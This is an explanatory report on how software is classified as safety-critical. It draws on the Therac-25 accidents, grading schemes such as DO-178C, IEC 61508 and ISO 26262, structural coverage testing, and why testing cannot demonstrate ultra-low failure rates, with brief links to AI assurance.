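# The distinction between safety-critical and non-critical software, applied to widely used systems and AI assurance

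## What makes software safety-critical, and where the distinction came from

Safety-critical software is software whose failure or wrong behaviour could lead to death, injury or comparable harm. Examples include the code that flies an airliner, sets railway signals or runs a heart pacemaker. Engineers build it under strict rules, and in many industries they must justify it to a regulator before anyone may use it. Most other software is non-critical. Its makers build and check it to ordinary commercial standards and fix failures when they occur.

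Whether software is safety-critical depends on the harm it can do to people, not on the quality of its code. Two programs can contain the same bug, yet one may need years of scrutiny while the other needs none. For example, two radiotherapy machines of the 1980s shared a software fault that killed two patients on one model and blew fuses on the other.

### The basic terms

Harm here means death, injury or damage of comparable gravity. A hazard is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a full-strength radiation beam with nothing between it and the patient. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Thomas (2017) uses the size of the risk to separate lower-risk "safety-related" systems, such as the temperature controller in a domestic oven, from safety-critical ones,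 such as the interlocking between railway signals and points. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and industry standards divide it into graded levels.

*System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, begins by defining safety in the most general sense as freedom from harm. Hardly any useful machine fully meets that definition, so engineers aim for something weaker. The US military standard quoted in the paper requires only "acceptable risk". Safety also differs from reliability. A car that often fails to start is unreliable but, as Thomas remarks, may be perfectly safe. Systems that are reliable but unsafe cause more trouble. A program can do exactly what its specification requires and still injure someone because the specification was wrong.

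In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety concerns what a system may do to its environment, and security concerns what the environment may do to the system. A security breach can lead to a safety problem, since an attacker who gets into a medical device may then hurt a patient with it.

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system has the properties its makers claim for it. Tests, code reviews and mathematical proofs supply evidence, but someone still has to explain why that evidence is enough to let an aircraft fly, for example. An assurance case sets out this explanation as a structured argument, supported by the evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification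 For Aircraft Software*, treats all safety certification as scrutiny of such an argument, including the many cases in which a standard lists the evidence to collect and nobody has written the argument down.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

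The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray mode needed a beam current about a hundred times as strong, because the equipment that shaped the X-rays also absorbed much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The danger was that the beam could be set for X-rays while the turntable was set for electrons. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of that hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the protection. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by reusing routines from older machines, and had left very little documentation.

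The first overdose happened at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia. The clinic's physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. When the physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, the company's engineers said it could not. A second overdose followed seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It modified the design anyway and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December 1985, Leveson and Turner report, the staff looking for a cause even X-rayed her heating pad. Their physicist later cited AECL's figure as a reason for not believing she had been overdosed.

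The two accidents that exposed the software fault happened in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electron and returned quickly to the bottom of the screen. One part of the program was already setting up the beam for X-rays and did not register the change. Another part did register it and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software did not check that the two settings matched. In the first accident, the console showed "Malfunction 54", a low-priority pause and a reading that suggested too small a dose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators of this machine did many times a week. One patient died after five months and the other after three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with the operator that the fault depended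 on typing speed, and had to practise before he could trigger it at will.

A third patient died after an overdose at Yakima in January 1987, according to a passage from Leveson's book *Safeware* reproduced in the University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*. Leveson and Turner trace that accident to a different software fault. AECL recalled the machines the same year and added hardware safeguards against software errors.

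Meanwhile, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the Tyler fault in the older Therac-20 and found it. Students trained on that machine, and each new class made odd mistakes at the console and corrected them in unusual ways. Some of those corrections triggered the same bug. Fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and the machine shut down. Because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, the fault had been only a nuisance for years, and nobody had reason to investigate it.

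The Therac-25 became the standard example of a fatal software failure. It showed many engineers for the first time that a machine with no broken part can deliver a lethal dose because of a few lines of code. But Leveson and Turner object to accounts that blame only the bug. The deaths also required a design without independent protection and a manufacturer that did not follow up reports. Fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the machine safe.

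### Why the safety analysis left the software out

AECL had carried out a safety analysis in 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis apparently left out programming errors, on the assumptions that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, with no justification.

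Thomas traces many of the techniques of safety engineering to chemical plants and oil refineries, at a time when people ran them by hand with valves, pumps and gauges. Pipes corroded and valves stuck. The plant's safety depended on the reliability of its parts, so engineers went through the parts one by one, asked how each could fail and worked out how reliable it had to be. They left design mistakes out of the calculation, which looks reckless now, because they assumed that good practice would take care of them.

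Nearly all software faults are mistakes in specification, design or coding. They are present from the start, and each will cause a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Thomas calls these systematic failures, as opposed to the random failures of ageing parts. An analysis that counts only random failures will therefore make almost any program look close to perfect. AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 treated the computer as one more component that might break. AECL brought the machine to market in 1982, the year aviation got its own software guidance, DO-178.

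The Therac-25's program divided its tasks into critical and noncritical. Ten times a second it ran the critical tasks first and gave the noncritical ones whatever time was left. The labels set scheduling priority and were not a safety classification. The task that handled the operator's keyboard was labeled noncritical, yet the fatal errors at Tyler began with a correction typed at that keyboard.

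### Safety as a property of the whole system

Much of the Therac-25's software had already run on the Therac-20 without hurting anyone. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Safety depends on what the software controls, what protection surrounds it and who uses it. A good record in one machine is therefore weak evidence that the software will be safe in another, and Leveson finds that engineers still overrate such records.

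American aviation law builds on the same idea. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, never software on its own, because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, the hazards are all in the environment. An autopilot command to pitch the nose down is just a signal until it reaches the control surfaces of a particular aeroplane, at a particular height, with people on board. The FAA therefore examines the code as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Regulators also expect good general workmanship, such as disciplined coding and thorough testing. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to expecting good metal in a component, though good metal does not show that a wing is the right shape.

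NASA applies the same logic to its own software. It classifies software as safety-critical if it causes or contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage afterwards, or detects a dangerous state and responds to it. Each such classification must trace back to a hazard analysis. Code that never moves a machine can therefore qualify if it detects danger and responds to it. Reading the code is not enough to classify it, because an unchanged program can become critical when someone removes the hardware that kept its errors from causing harm, which is roughly what AECL did.

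### How far the consequences reach

In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), the computer scientist John Knight defined a system as safety-critical if its failure could lead to consequences "that are determined to be unacceptable". The definition was deliberately broad. The class had traditionally consisted of medical devices, commercial aircraft, nuclear power and weapons, and Knight wanted to add the computers behind telephone networks, electricity, water, transport and banking. Failures in these systems can cause harm indirectly. For example, a long outage of 911, the American emergency number, will certainly lead to deaths or serious injuries.

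On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service switched from manual to computer-aided dispatch across its whole area at once. As demand rose through the day, the system almost stopped working, and Knight sees good reason to think that people died or were injured because ambulances came late.

Knight's argument also covers the tools engineers use to design and build other things. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, is safety-critical if the program it produces is. A program that calculates whether a bridge will stand is also safety-critical, because structural engineers assume its answers are right. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned operators of nuclear plants about two such programs, for which users had reported 150 errors. The commission did not know how the plants had used the programs in their safety analyses.

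Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* sorts these cases more neatly, into primary and secondary safety-critical software. The chapter section that O'Reilly hosts online as *Safety-critical systems* describes primary software as the controller inside a machine, where a malfunction makes the hardware malfunction and injure someone. The Therac-25's program is a clear example. Secondary software, such as Knight's bridge calculator, causes harm indirectly. According to Central Connecticut State University's course notes on Sommerville's idea, its failure produces faults in another system, often one made up of people as well as machines, and those faults can then have safety consequences.

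Hospitals have many secondary cases, though the people who buy the software do not always recognize it as safety software. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a hospital near Chicago whose pharmacy database failed, making every medication record inaccessible for almost a day. The pharmacy kept running because staff could collect paper records from the nurses' stations and retype them, and no patient was harmed. A fully electronic hospital would not have had those paper records, which guarded against a software failure as the protective circuits did in the Therac-20. The council thought that data-management software, though often regarded as noncritical, may pose far more serious risks to patients than physical devices do.

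Some of Knight's examples are stronger than others. Emergency telephones and structural calculations qualify because their failure can kill or injure people. Banking networks are harder to place because they mostly put money at risk, and Knight includes them by counting substantial economic loss as a serious consequence by itself. The phrase "determined to be unacceptable" also leaves open who decides. Treating telephone and banking systems as safety-critical would also worsen a problem described in Knight's own paper. Safety-critical development was already so slow and laborious that the paper estimates the effort would have to fall by roughly a factor of ten before engineers could build all the systems society was going to want. These objections don't refute Knight's underlying observation, which others have since repeated. Stevens, Ashmore and colleagues (2019), in *Developing Critical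 Software in the Modern Threat Environment*, note that more and more systems are becoming critical to large numbers of people, some of them without anyone having intended it.

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that AI researchers use "safety" to cover a wide range of harms, while safety engineers reserve it for harm that a system does to its surroundings. The two groups can therefore read the same sentence and disagree about its subject. For instance, Bloomfield and Rushby read the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit as centring on malicious users of very capable future systems, whereas an aviation engineer would start with faults inside the product. There is disagreement about whether engineers should widen their use of the word. This report uses "safety" in the engineers' sense and calls software "safety-critical" if it can cause death, injury or comparably grave harm,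 either directly or through another system that depends on it.

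## How a criticality level is assigned

A criticality level is a grade that a standard gives to a function or piece of software to set how rigorously developers must build and check it. Safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers start with the possible harms and work back to the software. They list the hazards and judge how severe the harm from each could be, how likely it is or how often people are exposed to it, and whether anyone could avert it. They then use a table to convert these judgements into a level, and the software gets the level of the worst hazard it can cause. Few standards use all these judgements, and hardly any account for how many copies of the product are in service.

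### Listing the hazards

Hazard analysis is the search for hazards, such as an autopilot pitching the nose down without a command. It usually has to be repeated, because a remedy can introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. Once engineers add it, they have to consider what happens when it fails.

For cars, part 3 of ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), sets out the procedure. Engineers may look for hazards using methods such as brainstorming, checklists, field studies and going through each function to ask how it could fail. They describe each hazard as something the vehicle does, such as braking without a command, and leave out its cause. They consider foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. They also have to ignore any safety mechanism they plan to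 build into the function, so that it cannot lower the criticality level. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, so engineers have to deal with a function that endangers someone while working as designed outside this standard.

The rest of the procedure depends on this list. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by failing to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to earlier work, where engineers missed a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after its MCAS flight-control software acted on bad sensor data. The analysis had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. If analysts miss or underrate a hazard, the software involved is assigned too low a level, and careful coding afterwards will not correct that mistake.

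### The grading schemes

Aviation grades software by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts failures into five classes, and the software standard DO-178C has a level for each:

| Class of failure | What it means | DO-178C level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | B |
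| Major | A significant cut in safety margins, possibly with injuries | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | E |

These definitions already include the crew's ability to cope, so it isn't scored separately. Likelihood is a target the system must meet, and the target is stricter when a failure would have worse results. A low likelihood of failure does not lower the software's level.

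IEC 62304 divides medical device software into three classes. Class A software cannot injure anyone, class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could kill or seriously injure someone. Developers must assume that the software will fail, but they may count protection outside it, such as a hardware interlock, when assigning the class. The code that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared could therefore have fallen into different classes on the two machines.

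IEC 61508 is the general standard for most other industries. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, says it covers roughly everything except avionics and medical equipment. Before it appeared in the late 1990s, engineers tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, a task that critics thought would never end. Under IEC 61508, they instead estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable.

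A safety integrity level (SIL) indicates how much of the required risk reduction a safety function must provide. Suppose a chemical reactor without protection would have a fatal accident about once in five years, and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. An automatic shutdown system that provides all of the reduction must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. It may therefore fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

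| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

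The US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, combines severity with the amount of control the software has. NC State University's *Dependable and Safety-Critical Systems*, a set of course slides, paraphrases its five control categories:

1. Autonomous software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else is in a position to detect a problem and step in.
2. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once.
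3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards around it.
4. Influential software supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. Software with no safety impact does none of these things.

The severity of a hazard and the software's degree of control over it together determine a criticality index, with 1 the most demanding. Autonomous software gets a 1 if its failure could be catastrophic, while influential software gets a 3 for a hazard of the same severity.

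None of these schemes relies on an estimate of how likely the software is to fail. According to the military standard, this probability is hard to determine for a single software function, and engineers cannot take it from historical data as they can for a valve. An appendix warns against confusing software criticality with risk, because criticality leaves out likelihood. Even in IEC 61508, the numerical bands apply to the whole safety function, and the software's level serves mainly to select development methods. A high level therefore means that a failure would have serious consequences, not that one is likely.

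### A car's steering, graded step by step

ISO 26262 has the most explicit procedure. Engineers score each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0, incredible, to E4, high probability. It measures how often people are in a situation where the failure would harm them, and has nothing to do with how often the failure occurs.
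- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. QM, for "quality management", ranks below A.

Take electric power steering, in which a motor adds force to the driver's own. The hazard is that the motor turns the wheel when the driver has not asked it to, on a two-way road at 80 km/h. The car could cross into oncoming traffic and kill someone, so severity is S3. People drive on such roads all the time, so exposure is E4. If the motor is stronger than the driver's arms, there is little the driver can do, which makes controllability C3. These scores are only illustrative, and a real manufacturer would have to record a rationale for each one. The part of the ISO table for S3 reads:

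| | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low exposure | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

The steering function is rated ASIL D. If the designers fitted a weaker motor that most drivers could hold against, controllability would improve to C2 and the level would drop to ASIL C. If the motor were so weak that almost anyone could overcome it, controllability would be C1 and the level ASIL B. A software limit on the original motor would not lower the level. Engineers consider the motor's torque when they score controllability because it is a physical property of the function, but they have to leave out the software limit at this stage because it is a safety mechanism inside the function.

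Adding the three class numbers reproduces the full table, though the standard does not present it as a sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step down on any scale therefore lowers the level by one grade. Each step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a tenfold change in probability, so each grade does too.

An engineer might be tempted to lower the exposure score by dividing "driving on a two-way road" into narrower situations, such as driving on one at dusk, in rain or on a left-hand bend. Each might rate only E2, and the steering would then fall from ASIL D to ASIL B even though the car was just as dangerous. ISO forbids lowering the level this way and recommends grouping similar situations together. If there is reasonable doubt about a score, engineers must choose the higher class. They must also assume that the driver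 is fit, licensed and careful, which is optimistic for a product sold to the general public.

The level then passes down to the software. Engineers restate the hazard as a safety goal, in this case that the steering must not apply force the driver did not request, and the goal carries ASIL D. They derive more detailed requirements from the goal and allocate them to components. Each requirement inherits ASIL D, as does the software that implements it. Engineers may use lower levels if they divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent components, for example two at ASIL B in place of one at ASIL D.

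### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's best-known safety figure is that a catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Early engineers had no such numbers and checked that no single fault would bring an aeroplane down. Designers later gave more safety-critical functions to increasingly complex systems. To keep this from making catastrophic accidents more likely, the FAA issued a circular in September 1982 that began to attach probabilities to failures.

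The figure came from accident records and a rough division. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems accounted for roughly a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, which gave a limit of one system-caused accident per ten million hours. But nobody could check a design against that limit until every system on the aeroplane had been analysed together. Regulators therefore assumed that a large aeroplane has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

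1 in 10 million per hour ÷ 100 conditions = 1 in a billion per hour for each condition.

Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, states in its account of the European rules that the assumption of a hundred such conditions was arbitrary. If an aeroplane had 300 and each only just met its target, the total would be three times the limit. The target was developed for airliners, but according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators planned to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

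In addition to the billion-hour target, the FAA's fail-safe principle requires designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, regardless of the calculated probability, and to make sure the result is not catastrophic. The probability calculations supplement engineering judgement.

The target is also defined in words, and this definition does depend on the size of the fleet. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. The FAA's underlying aim is to prevent such a failure on any transport aeroplane the rule covers, but it can only judge one application at a time.

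The numerical version instead divides the number of times a failure would occur across the fleet's whole life by the total hours the fleet flies. Doubling the number of aeroplanes doubles both figures, so fleet size cancels out.

If a type has 500 aeroplanes and each flies 60,000 hours before it retires, the fleet flies 30 million hours in all. At one failure per billion hours, the expected number of occurrences of any one catastrophic condition is 0.03, so the condition can reasonably be described as not anticipated. With 10,000 aeroplanes the expected number is 0.6, or a 45 per cent chance of at least one occurrence, and that description no longer fits, even though the design meets the same numerical limit. Over the assumed hundred conditions, the expected totals would be three accidents for the small fleet and sixty for the large one if every system performed exactly at its limit.

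MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* restates the original intention as a requirement that a given system failure should have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in ten million flight hours. That number of hours is fixed, and a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year would pass it in under four years.

The FAA leaves room for a stricter standard. An applicant should show, in a "sufficiently conservative" way, that the condition will not occur during the life of the fleet. For a very popular aeroplane, that could mean a probability lower than one in a billion per hour, but the per-hour figure does not adjust automatically for fleet size.

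### Whether the number of units counts

Aviation thus counts the fleet in its definition and loses it in the arithmetic. In the other schemes it mostly never appears:

| Standard | What sets the software's grade | Does the number of units in service enter? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | The risk reduction a safety function must supply | No. The bands apply to one function, per demand or per hour |
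| DO-178C | Severity, including the crew's ability to cope | Not in the level. The system's target refers to all aeroplanes of the type |
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability | No. A clause rules it out |
| IEC 62304 | Severity, after allowing for protection outside the software | No |
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity and degree of control | Not in the software index. A separate scale for hazards has a fleet column |

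ISO 26262 explicitly prohibits engineers from considering the number of vehicles equipped with a function when they estimate exposure. Otherwise, a manufacturer might argue that a function fitted to only a few cars exposes few people and so needs only a lower level, which would give the owners of those cars less protection for no good reason. But the same rule also stops the level from rising when the function goes into ten million cars.

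The numerical targets for car hardware are also per hour. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) gives the limit for ASIL D as one dangerous random hardware failure per hundred million hours. If each car runs for 300 hours a year, a thousand cars at that limit would have one such failure about every 330 years, and ten million cars would have about thirty a year.

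There are good reasons to leave fleet size out of the grading. A passenger's own risk does not depend on how many other people bought the same car. A level based on fleet size would also let a small manufacturer sell more dangerous vehicles than a large one, which few regulators would defend. And designers often don't know how many units they will sell. But the total harm still grows with the fleet. When the cause is a software fault, every unit has it, and many could fail at the same time.

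The severity scales do not distinguish between death tolls within their top class. The FAA defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more deaths, so an accident that kills two people and one that kills three hundred are both catastrophic. The top class in ISO 26262 covers fatal injuries regardless of the number of victims, even though the standard now applies to buses.

MIL-STD-882E comes closest to treating the fleet separately from the single item. Its hazard probability scale has one column for a single item and another for a fleet or inventory. For example, a "remote" hazard is unlikely but possible in the life of one item, while engineers can reasonably expect it to occur across a fleet. A footnote adds that the size of the fleet should be defined.

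The footnote matters because the two columns describe the same hazard only within a certain range of fleet sizes. Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident over the life of one item, which counts as remote under the standard's example figures. The accident would almost certainly never happen in a fleet of fifty, but it would happen about five times in a fleet of half a million. An analyst who leaves out the fleet size can choose whichever column looks better. The example figures are guidance, not a mandatory part of the standard.

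The two columns are used to assess a hazard's overall risk. The software's criticality index depends only on severity and control, so fleet size does not affect it. A function in fifty missiles would get the same index as the same function in half a million radios if their severity and control categories matched.

Either standard could change. ISO's catalogue lists the hazard analysis part of *Road vehicles* (2018) as due for revision. According to 2024 conference slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, a working group found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E.

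### Letting critical and ordinary code share a machine

A criticality level applies to a function, but one computer often runs several functions. Unless engineers can show that the software components on a computer will not interfere with one another, ISO 26262 requires them to develop every component to the highest level assigned to any of them. Without that evidence, a music player on the same processor as the brake controller would have to meet the brake controller's standard, which would make it very expensive to develop.

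The usual solution is partitioning, which means separating programs so that a fault in one cannot affect another. The crudest method is to give each program its own processor. The cheaper method is to keep them on the same processor and block the routes by which they could interfere with each other.

The NC State University slides list many of those routes. A faulty program may overwrite data that another depends on, use up the processor's time in an endless loop, or take a shared resource and never release it. It may also change hardware settings, for instance by slowing the processor's clock. Each route needs its own protection. A hardware memory protection unit stops a task from writing outside its own area, and privilege levels keep ordinary code away from sensitive settings. A watchdog timer restarts the system if a program stops signaling that it is running. Aircraft computers that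 host several functions also give each one a fixed time slot, so that a stuck program can waste only its own time.

Engineers have to build the partitioning mechanism to the highest criticality level of any software on the machine, because everything else depends on it. This lets them develop the music player to the usual standard for music players.

Separation also leaves some connections in place. The slides describe an oven with two independent controllers that check each other but read the same temperature sensor. If the sensor fails, both controllers use the same wrong reading, so the check doesn't catch the error. On the Therac-25, a memory barrier could have stopped the noncritical keyboard routine from overwriting the code that set up the beam. It would not have prevented the deaths at Tyler, because the routine was supposed to pass on the operator's entries. An argument for separation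 has to cover the inputs critical code accepts from other components as well as the interference it is protected from.

### What the lowest grade requires

Software at the lowest level of a scale is exempt from nearly all of these requirements. Software rated QM does not have to comply with ISO 26262, and the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough. DO-178C sets no objectives for level E software once the regulator has agreed to the classification. IEC 62304 still requires a plan, written requirements and testing for Class A software, but developers may skip the documented architecture, the detailed design and the checks on individual units of code. Under the military standard, software with no safety impact needs no safety-specific analysis or testing, though a record that someone assessed it is useful.

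Of the 36 combinations in the full ISO table, 18 are classed as QM, the lowest grade. Three of those 18 have the top severity score, which means that someone could die, but the situation is rare enough or easy enough to control that the total falls short of A. ISO acknowledges in a note that an event classed QM can still have consequences for safety. A situation that only one driver in a thousand meets each year still comes up 10,000 times a year in a fleet of ten million cars.

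Other events get no level, either because the only result is material damage (severity S0) or because any driver could deal with the problem (C0). One of ISO's examples of C0 is a car that loses drive in the garage as its owner tries to leave home, since the owner can put it back in park. A faulty update that did this to a million cars on the same morning would still be rated C0 for each car, including those whose owners were trying to reach a hospital.

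## What a higher level demands, and what testing can show

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could destroy an airliner, and none for level E software. An objective is something the developers must establish, for example that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. They can largely choose how to establish it, as long as the regulator agrees.

| Level | Objectives | Added to the level below | Objectives that need an independent check |
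|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 26 | 2 |
| C | 62 | 36 | 5 |
| B | 69 | 7 | 18 |
| A | 71 | 2 | 30 |

Above level E, the largest step is from D to C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, one level at a time. At level D, developers write high-level requirements for the software and check them against what the aircraft's designers asked for. They then test the finished program against those requirements, but can leave its internal design largely unexamined. At level C, they must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, and check the design and source code against them.

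Levels B and A add few objectives to those of level C but many independent checks, in which someone other than the author verifies the work. Level B adds thirteen of these checks, and level A adds another twelve. Holloway and Graydon conclude that all the differences between B and A concern how much confidence people can have in the software.

Developers also keep records that link each requirement to the one it came from and to the tests that check it. From level C upwards, the links run through the low-level requirements to the source code. Engineers call this traceability. They can follow the links down to see whether a requirement was implemented and tested, or up to see why a piece of code exists. Code that serves no requirement might do something nobody intended, so developers have to remove it or justify it.

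### Structural coverage

Developers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. This measure is called structural coverage, and it gets stricter with the level:

- At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once.
- At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false.
- At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. This is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

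Take the spoilers, panels on the wing that rise after landing to reduce lift. Suppose they should rise if the pilot has armed them and either main wheel is carrying weight. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Armed | Left wheel loaded | Right wheel loaded | Spoilers should rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |

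Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left wheel, 2 and 3 only in the right wheel, and 1 and 4 only in the arming. If a programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the program would require weight on both wheels. Two tests, one with everything on and one with everything off, would satisfy the level B rule. The faulty program would pass both of them but fail test 1.

It is less clear that this extra work finds many faults in practice. The National Research Council cites a 2001 study in which Andy German and Gavin Mooney found no discernible difference between the anomalies remaining in software certified to level A and to level B. Many of those anomalies were serious and related to safety. Because MC/DC is the main difference between the two levels, the council inferred that it does little to expose serious defects. In a survey the council also cites, 59 per cent of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed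 errors and 12 per cent said it never did, while 75 per cent called its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive. One comparison can't settle the matter. Level B is already strict, so level A may have little to add, though the serious defects that remained suggest there was more to find.

Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C rarely explains why a set of objectives is enough for its level. Members of the committee that wrote it agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but often disagreed about why. They agreed even less on why an objective belonged at one level and not another.

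### How much testing would be enough

A more direct approach would be to run the software for a long time and count the failures. Suppose it fails at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it gets through t hours without failing is then e^(−rt). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, testers need a failure-free run so long that software failing at rate r would have had only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

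e^(−rt) = 0.05, so rt = ln 20 ≈ 3, and t ≈ 3/r.

For aviation's target of one in a billion per hour, t is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The table also applies the formula to the upper limits that IEC 61508 sets for functions in frequent or constant use:

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Where it applies | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
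| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in a million | SIL 2 | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | A catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing alone could therefore support the lower levels, given enough machines, but not the top ones. These figures also assume no failures during testing. A single failure raises the amount of testing required from 3/r to about 4.7/r, and if engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, must start testing again.

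Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also ruled out reducing the testing by having separate teams write two versions of a program. If each version failed only occasionally, and independently of the other, both would hardly ever fail at once, so each would need only a modest amount of testing. But confirming that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as confirming the tiny failure rate directly.

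Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found the same limit that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They concluded that adding other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, could not justify a figure as low as one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use a rule of thumb from this work. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. Even by this more lenient criterion, the aviation target would require a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years on one machine.

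Testers must also choose inputs in the proportions that occur in real use, recognise every wrong output, and have grounds to think that the future will resemble the test. In September 2004, a control centre near Los Angeles lost voice contact with the aircraft it was directing because a countdown timer in its software had reached zero and shut the system down. Test runs shorter than the countdown would have missed the fault, however many there were. According to the National Research Council, the backup failed within a minute, and aircraft came too close to each other at least five times.

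Physical products are easier to test than software because small changes in conditions usually have small effects. If a beam holds at one load, it will almost certainly hold at a slightly smaller one, so engineers can learn a lot from a few tests. The National Research Council points out that software lacks this continuity. For example, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine treated patients correctly but malfunctioned when an operator made a particular correction quickly enough.

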